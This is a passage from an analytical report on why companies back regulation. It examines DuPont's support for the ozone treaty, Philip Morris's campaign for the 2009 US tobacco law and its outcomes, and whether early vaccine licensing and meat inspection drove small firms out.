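The treaty has worked well. Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 countries had phased out 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. In their 2022 assessment, scientists working for the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, so the treaty has slowed global warming.

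The public would have gained from this whatever DuPont's reasons were. The table applies the six tests to those reasons, mainly as they stood in 1986 and 1988.

| Test | DuPont's conduct | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| When did support begin? | In 1986, twelve years after the first warning, when new US rules seemed likely | Escape from stricter treatment |
| Did the firm have a substitute ready? | It already made HCFC-22 and had a lead on HFC-134a, which it still had to test | Advantage over rivals |
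| Did the text favor it over rivals? | The treaty bound European producers too and left HCFCs unregulated at first | Advantage over rivals |
| How did it treat stronger bills? | It opposed faster US action until 1990, then asked for it in 1991 | Escape at first, then advantage |
| Which firms opposed the rule? | European producers that still sold CFCs for aerosols | Advantage, or responsibility |
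| What did it give up before the law required it? | It promised to leave the CFC business but kept selling until substitutes were available | Advantage, with some support for responsibility |

The first test is less clear than it looks, because Steed and McFarland's calculations alarmed DuPont at the same time as the EPA did, and both men had a scientific reason to recommend a limit. But DuPont's conduct from 1981 to 1985 counts against the view that it acted out of responsibility. The company knew CFCs might cause serious harm and had promised to stop making them if the evidence became strong enough. Yet when the threat of regulation receded, it all but abandoned the research that would have let it keep that promise cheaply, and it resumed the work when the threat returned.

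The second, third and fifth results overlap. European producers distrusted the treaty partly because they feared that DuPont had a better substitute, so their opposition adds little to the evidence that it had one. DuPont's responses to stronger proposals are more informative. It endorsed a complete phase-out before the EPA did, which it would not have done if it had wanted only to escape a strict law. But it also fought the 1989 Senate bill, a year after accepting that CFCs had to go. It probably would not have done that if it had cared mainly about ozone, although it may have believed that substitutes would not be ready in time.

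Fear of US regulation most likely prompted DuPont to act in 1986, and the prospect of selling substitutes probably made a treaty more attractive than continued resistance. Concern about the science probably influenced some of the people involved, especially Steed and McFarland, and may have brought the 1988 announcement forward. But such concern had not changed the company's position in the years when CFCs faced no serious threat of new limits.

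## Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Unlike DuPont, which asked for limits on chemicals it expected to replace, Philip Morris had no replacement for the cigarette, and the law it supported kept cigarettes on sale. Philip Morris's reasoning is much easier to follow than DuPont's because lawsuits forced the company to release its internal papers.

### From the courtroom to Congress

Health groups had been petitioning the FDA to regulate cigarettes since the late 1970s. In August 1996 the agency claimed the power to regulate nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it. It planned to restrict advertising that children saw and to require a label calling each pack a "Nicotine-Delivery Device". Philip Morris and four other cigarette makers sued.

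The tobacco companies based their argument on the FDA's own standard, which allows a drug or device on the market only if it is safe and effective. No cigarette could pass, they said, so the agency would have to ban them all, which Congress had plainly never intended. The FDA won in a trial court in 1997 but lost on appeal in 1998, and the Supreme Court ruled against it in March 2000. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) explains, the agency could then regulate tobacco only if Congress passed a new law.

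The companies were doing much worse in other courts, where many states had sued them for the cost of treating sick smokers. In 1997 the companies agreed to a national settlement that would have given the FDA limited authority, but Congress did not give the approval it needed. The Senate considered a stricter bill in 1998 but did not pass it. Later that year, 46 states settled with the four largest companies for $206 billion over 25 years. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* calls this the largest payment to the public by any industry in history. The settlement restricted advertising that children might see, but it gave the FDA no power over cigarettes.

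Philip Morris was already reconsidering its position in 1998, when Mark Berlind, one of its lawyers, wrote a confidential 23-page paper recommending that the company campaign for regulation. Landman, a critic of the industry who published extracts from it, reports that Berlind compared cigarettes with guns, alcohol, gambling and fatty foods. He found no case in which unelected officials could ban such a product or order major design changes to reduce its risks. He wanted a law that would let the government check that manufacturers did not add to the "inherent risks" of smoking, while adults remained free to accept those risks. He also warned that the FDA's existing standard could lead to "a new Prohibition".

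Philip Morris called its campaign for regulation the Regulatory Strategy Project. An article about it on SourceWatch, a wiki critical of corporate lobbying, dates the project to about 1999. It says the company insisted that the FDA be unable to ban cigarettes or make them unpalatable, and that federal law displace some state rules. In public, the company said it wanted a dialogue and had no specific proposals, but its law firm had produced a 27-page draft bill by January 31, 2000.

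Philip Morris wrote that draft seven weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, so it was drafting a law to give the FDA authority while asking the court to deny the agency that authority. The two positions were consistent, since the company objected to the safe-and-effective standard and wanted a different one. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013), who studied tobacco companies' efforts to influence the scientific advice given to the FDA, found similar preparations in a 1999 company presentation, which called it "desirable to work with regulators" on how to measure the harm from new products.

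Philip Morris campaigned harder for legislation after March 2000, so the 1996 rule cannot have been its only concern. The company still feared stricter treatment from a future Congress. Its executives thought that some regulation was inevitable and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would be gentler than a later Democratic one.

### What the company's papers show

McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris’s pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, searched the archive for papers dated from October 1998 to December 2004. They began with the terms "FDA", "regulatory strategy" and "societal alignment", then added names and phrases they found in the results. They retrieved more than 18,000 documents, of which about 3,000 were relevant.

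Researchers concluded that Philip Morris wanted regulation mainly to repair its image. In the early 1990s it scored no more than 34 out of 100 for favorability in its own surveys, and in 1997 and 1998 between 45 and 49 percent of Americans viewed it unfavorably. The company believed that its reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. In March 2001 Steve Parrish, the head of corporate affairs, told the board that government regulation was part of a plan, called Societal Alignment, to make people see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate company.

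A company poll that month suggested that this could work. Half of adults had an unfavorable view of the company, but the figure fell to 35 percent when they learned that it supported FDA regulation.

Philip Morris also tested which explanation of its change of mind people would believe. Members of the 12 focus groups it commissioned found business reasons more plausible than moral ones. In an internal memo, the company then chose stability, predictability and uniformity as its main messages, along with the need to ensure that only informed adults smoked. These may have been real reasons, but the company chose to stress them, including the self-interested ones, because they were persuasive.

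The company designed some of its policy polls to make its own position look moderate. In one, it asked voters whether the government should leave the industry alone or regulate it nearly out of existence, then offered a compromise that resembled the company's proposals. Seventy percent accepted the compromise. Philip Morris showed its polling to Republican legislators, who were often reluctant to support more regulation, and told them the issue mattered to suburban women.

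The company's own research also found that 63 percent of Americans agreed that FDA regulation would lead people to think cigarettes can be safe. In UCSF's announcement of the study, *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005), Malone gives this as a reason for caution about any bill acceptable to the company.

Philip Morris's other large concern was lawsuits. In 1965 Congress required a health warning on cigarette packs and barred the states from adding their own. The Supreme Court later held that the 1965 law, as amended, also blocked some lawsuits by smokers, including claims that advertisements should have carried clearer warnings. In early 2000 Senator Bill Frist's staff drafted an FDA bill that would have repealed this protection. Philip Morris was prepared to give up FDA regulation altogether to keep the protection, and its chief lobbyist, John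 Scruggs, reported to colleagues that he had told the staff the company would do "everything in our power to kill this bill".

Philip Morris also hoped that supporting regulation would help it in court. The Justice Department had accused the cigarette companies of racketeering, and Philip Morris cited its support for regulation as proof that it had changed. *Is Philip Morris Driving the FDA Regulation Train?*, by the advocacy group PR Watch, lists the transfer of legal liability to the FDA among the company's aims. McDaniel and Malone conclude more cautiously that a better image might make the company more credible to jurors.

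The search term and the dates of the documents limit these findings. "Societal alignment" was the name of an image campaign, so a search for it was bound to turn up documents about image. McDaniel and Malone report no memo that gives market share as a reason for seeking regulation, but they were not looking for one, and a marketing department might have used different words. Most of the documents date from 2000 and 2001. The archive then held only 115 Philip Morris documents from 2003 and none from 2004, the year in which the company first backed a much stronger bill. The documents are therefore good evidence of why Philip Morris wanted a weak law, but provide little evidence of why it accepted a stronger one.

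### The talks with health groups

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the leading anti-smoking lobby, was suspicious at first. Its president, Matthew Myers, asked in an early statement what Philip Morris meant by regulation, and whether it would let the FDA reduce or eliminate nicotine.

In 2001 Philip Morris favored two bills, one by Frist and a narrower one by Representative Tom Davis. The Davis bill would have prevented the FDA from making cigarettes unpalatable. The Campaign and three large health charities called this a loophole, since a company could cite any small fall in smoking as proof that a required change had spoiled the taste. Philip Morris tried to hide its role. Parrish told *The Washington Post* that the company did not back the Davis bill, while its public relations firm was apparently preparing talking points for Davis.

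Other cigarette companies opposed both bills. One of Philip Morris's lawyers told a congressman that their opposition would keep people from seeing the effort as "pro-tobacco". The company therefore had a reason to welcome that opposition even if it expected no market advantage over its rivals.

In June 2001, after Democrats took control of the Senate, Scruggs decided that Philip Morris needed a deal with Senator Edward Kennedy. A member of Kennedy's staff had reportedly pointed out that the senator could win the health groups' support and block unwelcome amendments. Lawmakers then negotiated for months, trying to balance the demands of the health groups and the company. In 2004 Kennedy and Senator Mike DeWine sponsored the first bill that both sides supported. It passed the Senate but was dropped in talks with the House.

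Philip Morris supported the bill in 2004, and shortly afterwards one of its executives boasted in public that the company had "partnered" with the leading health organizations. The organizations wrote to demand that it stop using the word. McDaniel and Malone suspect that Philip Morris expected the bill to fail that year. If so, its support in 2004 is weak evidence of what it wanted. Its support in 2009 is stronger evidence, because by then the bill was likely to pass.

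Some critics thought the company's real purpose was to split its opponents. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing* for regulation traces this aim to Project Sunrise, a 1996 planning exercise in which the company considered how to divide and discredit anti-smoking groups. The anti-smoking movement did split over the bill. But the company made that plan before it settled on FDA regulation, so the split may have been a welcome side effect.

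The sponsors reintroduced the bill on February 15, 2007. The House passed it in 2008, but the Senate did not take it up. After Barack Obama became president, the Senate approved it 79 to 17 on June 11, 2009, and the House gave final approval the next day, 307 to 97. Reason's *Philip Morris, Hero of the Anti-Smoking Movement*, published on the day Obama signed the bill, noted that a *New York Times* columnist had jointly credited Myers, Parrish and David Kessler, who had led the FDA in 1996.

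### What Philip Morris asked for and what it got

The table compares the company's position in 2000 and 2001 with the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009).

| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted | What Congress enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | No power to ban cigarettes or eliminate nicotine | The FDA may not ban all cigarettes or cut nicotine to zero |
| Taste | No changes that make cigarettes unappealing | No such limit |
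| Warnings | Text only, on 25 percent of the pack | Color pictures on the top half of the front and back |
| "Light" and "ultra light" | Companies may keep using the words | Not allowed without FDA permission |
| Advertising to adults | No new limits | The FDA may restrict it as far as the Constitution allows |
| Claims of reduced risk | The FDA should consider only the benefit to individual smokers | The product must also benefit the population as a whole |
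| State law | Keep the protection against lawsuits | Kept, but states may limit where and when cigarette advertisements appear |

Philip Morris lost on most of these points, but it won on the two where a loss would have threatened it most, the survival of its product and its defense against lawsuits.

Philip Morris also gave up less by making some of these concessions in 2009 than it would have in 2001. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the company and its competitors had violated the racketeering law, and ordered them to stop using words such as "light". In December 2008 the Supreme Court let smokers sue Philip Morris for deceiving them with those words. An appeals court upheld Kessler's ruling in May 2009, three weeks before Congress passed the act. By then the courts were likely to ban the words anyway, so Philip Morris lost little by accepting a ban that applied to every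 company.

### Who gains from the law

The act exempts every tobacco product that was on the US market on February 15, 2007, the day the sponsors reintroduced the bill (Redhead and Burrows, *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, 2007). The date has an innocent explanation, since a later one would have given companies time to rush out new products. But the cutoff also let Marlboro and every other established brand stay on sale without ever showing that they met the new standard.

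Under premarket review, a company needs the FDA's permission to sell a newer product. It can show that the sale would be appropriate for the protection of public health, which is very hard for an ordinary cigarette, or that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one sold on the 2007 date. The second route is easier for an established company because it has the recipes and test results for its own older brands, while a newcomer has to compare its product with another company's.

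Congress let companies that introduced a product between the cutoff and March 2011 keep selling it until the FDA ruled against it, provided they filed a report by the end of that period. Reynolds and Lorillard could use this provision too. Premarket review therefore protects all the existing companies from newcomers, but it favors Philip Morris over its existing rivals mainly by making it hard for them to challenge Marlboro with a new product.

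The act told the FDA to reissue its 1996 rule, which limited advertisements in publications with many young readers to black text on a white background. The rule also banned brand sponsorship of sports and concerts. Such limits tend to help the best-known brand, which was Philip Morris's Marlboro.

Congress banned strawberry, clove, chocolate and other flavors but exempted menthol, which accounted for more than a quarter of a $70 billion market. The Congressional Research Service reports that many people saw the exemption as a concession to win Philip Morris's support. More than three-quarters of African American smokers used menthol brands. In 2008, seven former US health secretaries urged Congress to ban menthol too.

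The menthol exemption fits poorly with a plan to hurt rivals. Lorillard, which opposed the bill, earned about nine-tenths of its revenue from Newport, the best-selling menthol cigarette. A menthol ban would have cost Philip Morris some sales but might have ruined Lorillard. If Philip Morris did insist on the exemption, it valued its own menthol sales, or the principle that the government should not ban popular cigarettes, more than the chance to cripple a competitor.

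The law bars the FDA from reducing nicotine to zero, but the agency may still reduce it to a level that does not cause addiction, which could damage sales almost as much. It must first consider whether smokers would turn to the black market. In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) expected such requirements to lead to years of lawsuits.

The act lets states set stricter rules on sales, taxes, use and the placing of advertisements, but not their own standards for what a cigarette contains. Fire safety is an exception, because states had already required cigarettes that go out by themselves while the industry blocked federal action. Glantz and colleagues feared that the ban on state content standards would prevent similar experiments. The ban saves the most money for companies that sell in every state, which included Reynolds and Lorillard as well as Philip Morris.

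Tobacco companies pay fees that fund the FDA's regulation of tobacco. The total rose from $235 million in 2010 to $672 million in 2018, which is still less than 1 percent of what the cigarette market was worth in 2009. Each company pays roughly in proportion to its sales, so the fees do not favor large firms as a fixed compliance cost would.

The law also gives small manufacturers at least four extra years to meet manufacturing standards, lets them spread their product tests over four years and allows them to share a laboratory. A company trying to drive out small competitors would not have wanted these clauses, although it might have accepted them to get the bill passed.

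Philip Morris wanted to sell "reduced exposure" cigarettes, which give smokers less of some toxic substance, before anyone had shown that they prevent disease. The act allows such sales for up to five years at a time if a reduction in disease is reasonably likely and tests show that the marketing does not mislead smokers. Congress based these conditions on the advice of an Institute of Medicine committee that Philip Morris had tried to influence. Tan and colleagues found that tobacco companies were pleased with the committee's report, but acknowledged that the committee might have reached the same conclusions without the companies' efforts.

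### The objections of Reynolds and Lorillard

Philip Morris had about half of the US cigarette market in 2009, while R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard together had about 38 percent. Both smaller companies said they could accept some regulation. Reynolds stressed the need for a "level playing field", and Lorillard warned that the FDA might eventually ban the conventional cigarette. The Congressional Research Service thought they mainly feared the advertising limits, which could allow Philip Morris to preserve its lead.

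One doctor who campaigned against smoking told a US Senate committee in 2007 that the bill could be renamed the "Marlboro Protection Act". Rival companies' objections are some of the best evidence for the competitive explanation, because those companies knew the market and were spending their own money to resist the bill. But they also had a motive to exaggerate, because an argument about unfair competition was more likely to impress legislators than a complaint that the law would reduce smoking.

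Not all of Philip Morris's competitors saw the advantage from the start. *Thank You for Regulating*, a law review article Barker wrote shortly before the act passed, quotes a veteran lobbyist for a competitor who called Philip Morris's positions "nuts" in 2002. If the main purpose had been to freeze market shares, an experienced rival should have been able to recognize that.

### The dispute among health advocates

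Glantz and colleagues thought that even a perfect law would help Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve an industry's existing order, and the company led its industry. Their larger objection was based on earlier tobacco regulation. The warning labels of 1965 did the companies little harm, and in return Congress stopped states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising for more than 40 years. In 1970 health groups helped get cigarette advertisements off television, but this also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to run to balance them. Those messages had been reducing smoking more than the advertisements increased it.

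They contrasted these bargains with the ban on smoking on airliners, which health groups won in stages from 1988 to 2000 against the industry's fierce opposition. They also objected to the three nonvoting seats for tobacco interests on the FDA's new advisory committee. Industry scientists had used a similar seat in a government working group, set up in 1968, to obstruct research on the harm from cigarettes.

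Other critics worried about how the public would see cigarettes. *New Research Suggests FDA Tobacco Regulation Would Be Enormous Victory* (2005), a blog post by an opponent of the bill, predicted that smokers would see FDA oversight as a stamp of approval, that states would stop funding anti-smoking programs and that lawsuits would essentially end. Andrew von Eschenbach, who led the FDA under President George W. Bush, also feared that people would think cigarettes were safe. Barker argued that regulating tobacco would overwhelm the FDA, which had no experts on ordinary tobacco products.

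Myers, in *FDA legislation* (2007), replied that health groups should judge the bill by whether it would save lives, whoever else supported it. Sixty-three national health organizations and more than 300 state and local ones backed the bill. He pointed out that it was stronger than the 1998 Senate bill, which the whole public health community had supported, and lacked the loopholes of 2001. In his view, Philip Morris had moved toward the health groups' position, which had not changed. The table above largely supports his account.

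Myers also took the opposition of every other tobacco company as a sign that most of the industry thought the bill was bad for it. That inference is weaker, because Reynolds and Lorillard would have opposed a bill that left the industry as a whole unharmed but moved business to Philip Morris.

Supporters of the compromise believed that no FDA law could pass without it. Glantz and colleagues replied that its terms were set when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and that the 2008 election and the racketeering judgment had made a better law possible. The Senate vote gives their argument some support, since the bill received 79 votes, well above the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Health groups could perhaps have removed the industry's committee seats and still had enough votes. But nobody knows how many senators would have changed sides if Philip Morris had fought the bill. In 2001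 its staff met with 650 business and other organizations in three months to build support for its position, and the company could have used the same network against a law it disliked. Removing a larger concession, such as the menthol exemption, would have been much riskier.

### What happened after 2009

Philip Morris had held about half of the cigarette market since around 2000, and it still did ten years after the act. Its share was about 46 percent in 2024. Marlboro's share stayed a little above 40 percent throughout. Shares were just as stable before the law as after it, although the later period looks like the frozen market that Reynolds and Lorillard feared. The largest change came when Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015 and acquired the Newport brand.

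The advertising limits cannot explain much, because the most important one, the rule on black-and-white advertisements, never took effect. Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller companies sued in August 2009, without Philip Morris, and the courts struck down the rule as a violation of free speech.

By the March 2011 deadline, companies had filed about 3,500 reports claiming that new products were substantially equivalent to older ones. The FDA issued its first decisions in June 2013, allowing two new cigarettes and refusing four other products. Both cigarettes were versions of Newport, so Lorillard was the first company to get new products through a review that it had expected to favor Philip Morris.

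The barrier was much higher for e-cigarettes, which had barely reached the United States by the 2007 cutoff. The FDA extended its authority to them in May 2016, according to Counter Tobacco, an anti-smoking organization. Companies applied to sell millions of e-cigarette products, most of them flavored liquids, and the agency rejected about 99 percent. By July 2025 it had authorized 39, all from four companies. Cigarette makers owned three of the four, including NJOY, which Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, had bought in 2023.

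This is the clearest case of the act keeping out newcomers, and it may also have kept some smokers from switching to a less harmful product. But it is poor evidence of why Philip Morris supported the bill, because hardly anyone in 2007 expected e-cigarettes to become a serious competitor. The FDA also had a public health reason for most of the refusals, since sweet flavors attract teenagers and the companies had not shown that flavored products helped adults enough to outweigh that risk.

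Despite the law's barrier to new products, shops sell large numbers of flavored disposable vapes, mostly made in China, that the FDA has never authorized. Altria estimated in 2024 that such products made up more than 60 percent of the e-cigarette market. In 2023 Reynolds petitioned the FDA to act against them, and NJOY sued dozens of manufacturers and sellers. Both companies had paid for the right to sell e-cigarettes legally and were losing customers to firms that had not. A health group could seek the same enforcement to protect children, but these companies' actions fit the competitive explanation better than anything Philip Morris did before 2009.

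Although the industry had seats on the advisory committee, the committee concluded in March 2011 that removing menthol cigarettes would benefit public health. The FDA did not propose a ban until April 2022. The Biden administration put off a decision in 2024, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Meanwhile, Massachusetts and California banned the sale of menthol cigarettes on their own, because the act lets states regulate sales. Glantz and colleagues were right about how slow federal rules would be, but the act restricted state laws less than they feared.

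The 2009 law required graphic warnings on cigarette packs, and the FDA chose nine in 2011. Reynolds, Lorillard and other companies sued, and an appeals court struck down the warnings the next year. The FDA issued a new set in 2020, and this time Philip Morris also sued. A judge in Texas blocked the new warnings in 2022, an appeals court revived them in 2024, and the same judge blocked them again in January 2025. Cigarette packs still carried the small text warnings of the 1980s that year.

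In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the FDA proposed to limit nicotine to 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco, more than 95 percent below the usual level. The agency had not finalized the rule by the end of that year. Altria opposed both this proposal and the menthol ban, consistent with its earlier aim of using regulation to preserve the existing product.

Government surveys found that 20.6 percent of US adults smoked in 2009 and 11.6 percent in 2022. Among high school students, the figure fell from 19.5 percent in 2009 to 3.8 percent in 2021. Both rates fell faster than in the years before the act. But cigarette sales fell by roughly 4 percent a year both from 2001 to 2009 and from 2009 to 2022. According to the Federal Trade Commission, companies sold about 398 billion cigarettes in 2001, 290 billion in 2009 and 174 billion in 2022.

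The act probably deserves little credit for this decline. The measures that could have reduced smoking most, on menthol, nicotine and graphic warnings, never took effect, though the ban on sweet flavors and the limits on sales to minors probably helped somewhat. Congress separately raised the federal cigarette tax by 62 cents a pack in April 2009, many young people turned to e-cigarettes instead, and the legal age for buying tobacco rose to 21 in 2019. The act gave the public a regulator with strong powers, but the regulator has so far used few of them successfully against cigarettes.

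Lawsuits continued after the act, despite the prediction that it would end them. Congress wrote into the law that it does not change anyone's liability for a harmful product, and Florida juries continued to award smokers damages against Philip Morris for years. If the company expected FDA regulation to protect it in court, it got less protection than it hoped for.

### The six tests

| Test | Philip Morris's conduct | Explanation that fits best |
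|---|---|---|
| When did support begin? | Between 1997 and 2000, during costly lawsuits and decades after scientists had shown the harm | Escape from stricter treatment |
| Did the firm have a substitute ready? | No proven one, but it had the leading brand | Weak evidence for advantage over rivals |
| Does the text favor it over rivals? | The 2007 cutoff and advertising limits help the leader; the menthol exemption helped Lorillard, and fees follow sales | Advantage, but only in part |
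| How did it treat stronger bills? | It threatened to kill one in 2000, then backed a stronger bill from 2004 | Escape at first; unclear later |
| Which firms opposed the rule? | Reynolds and Lorillard, along with health advocates who thought it too weak | Advantage, with some support for escape |
| What did it give up before the law required it? | Very little; it kept using "light" until the act took effect | Not responsibility |

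The last result is the strongest evidence against the view that Philip Morris acted out of responsibility. In November 2001 the National Cancer Institute reported that "light" cigarettes had not reduced the risk to smokers. The large health groups asked the companies to drop the word, and Philip Morris refused, saying that it helped smokers compare taste and tar. The company could argue that its customers would have moved to another brand, but a responsible firm with that worry would have asked Congress to ban such terms. Philip Morris was asking Congress at the time for a law that would let every company keep using them.

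The competitive explanation is plausible but has less support than the phrase "Marlboro Protection Act" suggests. Philip Morris could expect to benefit from a stable market, which probably made the law easier to accept. But McDaniel and Malone report no sign that its executives planned the campaign around market share. The menthol exemption also spared a weaker rival, and Philip Morris's share was stable with or without the act.

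Philip Morris's support for regulation is best explained as an attempt to avoid stricter treatment by juries and a hostile public as well as by legislators. The company's papers from 1998 to 2001 repeatedly discuss its reputation, its lawsuits and the danger that a later Congress would pass a harsher law. This explanation is most certain for its support of the mild bills of 2001. Its reasons for accepting the tougher version are less certain, though by 2009 the courts had already taken away some of what it would have been defending, and the act still ruled out a ban on cigarettes.

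## Whether such rules drive out small firms: vaccines, meat, toys and studies of many firms

Critics of firms that ask for regulation often predict that small businesses will be unable to afford to comply, as David Sacks did about Anthropic's plan. The 2009 tobacco act is a poor test of this prediction because a few large companies already sold most US cigarettes when Congress passed it. The markets for vaccines, meat and toys had far more small producers when Congress regulated them.

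Small firms close every year, so a fall in their number after a law passes does not prove that the law caused it. Some closures also serve a safety law's purpose, because the public is better off without a firm that sells contaminated vaccine.

### Vaccines and antitoxins

Diphtheria, a throat infection, killed many American children in the 1890s. Doctors treated it with antitoxin, a serum made by injecting horses with the diphtheria poison and drawing their blood. In 1901 the St. Louis health department was making antitoxin with a part-time bacteriologist, a janitor and horses stabled at the poorhouse. It released untested serum from a horse that had developed tetanus, and 13 children died, according to *Early Developments in the Regulation of Biologics* (Coleman, 2016).

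That autumn about 80 people in Camden, New Jersey, developed tetanus after smallpox vaccinations, and 11 of them died. Investigators never determined the cause, though many suspected the vaccine. In Chicago, parents refused antitoxin after the news from St. Louis, and diphtheria deaths rose by a third in November.

Congress passed the Biologics Control Act the next year. It banned the sale of vaccines and antitoxins across state lines unless the producer had an annual license from the federal health service.

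In *Biologics Centennial*, a short history, the FDA's historian Junod (2002) credits the medical society of the District of Columbia with proposing the law. Coleman argues that the large commercial producers were behind it. The bill became law in under three months, without hearings, floor debate or a recorded vote, although the senators who controlled that Congress were hostile to regulating business. The same senators held up the Food and Drugs Act, which some industries opposed, until 1906. Coleman's case is circumstantial because the archives no longer hold the health service's papers on the bill, but the bill's speed is hard to explain any other way.

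The companies mainly feared that governments would take over their business. New York City had made smallpox vaccine since the 1870s and antitoxin since 1895, and in June 1902 the Massachusetts health board recommended that the state make vaccine and give it away. H.K. Mulford of Philadelphia, one of the two leading producers, had sued several times to stop governments from making these products. The other, Parke-Davis of Detroit, had complained to Senator James McMillan about free livestock vaccine from the Department of Agriculture. McMillan told the department that it "should no more distribute serum than it should distribute pitch-forks". His committee later handled the 1902 bill.

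Parke-Davis may also have wanted to burden smaller producers. A few weeks after the act passed, it wrote to the health service that "the regulations cannot be too stringent for us" and suggested requiring expert scientists, a veterinarian, modern buildings and thorough tests. Most of these are fixed costs, which a small producer would have struggled to pay. They are also sensible precautions for making medicine from horse blood, and Coleman thinks the two motives cannot be separated. The health service did not adopt the list at first. Its 1903 regulations covered only procedures, and it set its first manufacturing requirement, a test of every batch of smallpox vaccine for contamination, in 1906.

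The companies had wanted a federal license that would reassure customers, but they resisted when the health service asked for more power under a bill that might have taken some of their products off the market. The bill, introduced in 1914, would have made it a crime to sell a contaminated product, even one from a licensed plant. The manufacturers' association opposed it, partly because it thought the bill would let officials refuse licenses for products that did not work, although it contained no such provision. The association eventually dropped its objections and the House passed the bill in December 1916, but the Senate never took it up. Antitoxin producers had, however, asked the health service for a standard for measuring the strength of their serum, even though the 1902 act did not require one.

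Several small producers did close. The surgeon general reported that inspectors had visited ten plants and recommended refusing licenses to four. Two of the four corrected the faults and passed a second inspection. Several other producers closed rather than be inspected. A later history, *An Analysis of the United States and United Kingdom Smallpox Epidemics (1901–5)*, reports that four firms went out of business.

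The longer record is mixed. *Early smallpox vaccine manufacturing in the United States* (Esparza, Lederman and colleagues, 2020) lists the 14 best-known "vaccine farms" of 1897, most of them small businesses that doctors had started with a stable and an operating room. By 1912 only eight establishments were licensed to make smallpox vaccine, and just two of them clearly descended from farms on the 1897 list. But many farms were short-lived even before there was any law, and large companies with trained bacteriologists had entered the market in the late 1890s. Mulford hired its vaccine expert away from one of the farms in 1898.

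Licensing also did not close the market to small firms. Coleman notes that the first published list of license holders, in 1904, included eight makers of smallpox vaccine, the same number as in 1912. One of the eight in 1912 was essentially a one-man business in Milwaukee. Another, Cutter, had started as a small laboratory in Fresno, California, and sold its first smallpox vaccine in 1904, after the law took effect.

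Newspapers soon accused the antitoxin companies of forming a trust and raising prices by half. *The Alleged Serum Trust* (1904), a pair of company letters in a Texas medical journal, denies it, but the prices in the letters give the accusation some support. Parke-Davis and its Detroit neighbor Frederick Stearns had both stopped selling their weaker grade of serum, and their new list prices were identical. Parke-Davis had charged $2.25 for 1,000 units of its concentrated grade and $1.50 for the weaker grade. It now offered a single grade for $2.00. Doctors who had bought the concentrated grade paid 11 percent less, while those who had bought the weaker grade paid a third more but got a stronger serum with a syringe included.

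The licensing law was probably not the main cause. Parke-Davis complained in its letter that Chicago had bought New York City's surplus serum for years, and had then forced prices down by playing producers against each other. New York stopped selling outside the city in 1903. The companies may have gained more from losing this public competitor than from losing a few vaccine farms. Public production continued, however. New York's health department obtained its own license, and Massachusetts later expanded its program.

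Coleman reports that the act greatly reduced the bacteria in vaccines. Before 1902, vaccination often left people with an arm so sore that they could not work for days or weeks, but this became unusual afterwards.

The plants that failed inspection were presumably among the dirtier ones, so at least some of the producers that left the market were less safe than those that stayed. But small firms had not caused either disaster of 1901. A city government made the St. Louis serum, and almost all the vaccine used in Camden came from Mulford, which then received the second license issued under the act.

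### Meat inspection

The 1906 scandal again involved the industry's leading firms. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in the Chicago packinghouses, and investigators sent by President Theodore Roosevelt confirmed much of it. An 1891 law had already introduced federal inspection of animals, mainly to reassure foreign buyers. Senator Albert Beveridge proposed inspecting all meat sold across state lines and the plants that processed it.

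The large packers accepted compulsory inspection but fought over its terms. Beveridge wanted them to pay a fee for each animal and to print the date on canned meat. The packers wanted the government to pay, objected to the dates and asked for a special right to challenge inspectors' decisions in court. Congress provided $3 million a year for inspection and didn't require the dates, but it left out the special right to go to court.

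The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the big packers had favored inspection all along. European governments had restricted American meat on health grounds, and a federal stamp would help reopen those markets. Inspection would also impose the same standards on smaller packers, whose bad meat could damage the whole trade's reputation.

Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, traces the 1891 meat inspection law to the packers' opponents. Local slaughterhouses were losing customers because refrigerated railroad cars let the Chicago companies sell cheap beef nationwide. Farmers feared the packers' power as buyers of cattle. Libecap links the law to the Sherman Antitrust Act, passed a year earlier, because both reflected alarm about the packers. He also doubted that diseased beef was a serious problem at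 the time, according to a passage quoted in Mises Wiki's *Meat packing*, a libertarian account of the law.

The two readings partly concern different laws. Libecap explains why Congress acted in 1891, while Kolko's argument extends to 1906, when the packers' exports were at risk again. Newman, an economist and fellow of the libertarian Mises Institute, builds on Kolko but thinks the packers were mostly on the defensive, lobbying to turn other interest groups' repeated proposals for harsh inspection rules and antitrust measures into something they could profit from. Newman's account fits the events of 1906 better than Kolko's, because the packers spent their effort on changing Beveridge's proposal.

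Newman concludes that the 1906 law gave large firms larger inspection subsidies and that compliance costs drove smaller competitors out of business. The larger subsidies are weak evidence that the law favored large firms. If inspection cost 5 cents an animal, a packer that slaughtered a million animals would receive $50,000 and one that slaughtered 10,000 would receive $500, but both would save 5 cents an animal. If packers had paid the fee, it would not have burdened small interstate packers more than large ones either. The fee would have helped local butchers instead, who did not have to pay for inspection because the law did not cover meat sold within a state. The large packers' resistance to the fee therefore looks more like an attempt to protect themselves than to hurt smaller rivals.

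A more plausible reason for small packers to have closed is the cost of rebuilding a plant to meet sanitary standards, a fixed cost that the government did not pay. But on Libecap's evidence, refrigerated beef had been displacing local slaughterhouses since the 1880s, so many of them might have closed even without the law. Newman dates the end of the Chicago packers' advantage to the depression of 1920 and later changes in technology.

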